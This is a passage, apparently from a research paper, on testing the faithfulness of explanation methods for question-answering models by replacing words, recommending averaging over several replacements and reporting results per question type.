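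Replacing a word removes the old word but also adds a new one, which can itself affect the prediction, so a single replacement can mislead. Averaging over several replacements for each word would help. The tester should also report results separately for each class and type of question, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of judging a method as a whole. An explanation method could work well for questions about years and badly for questions about definitions, and an average over all questions would hide this.
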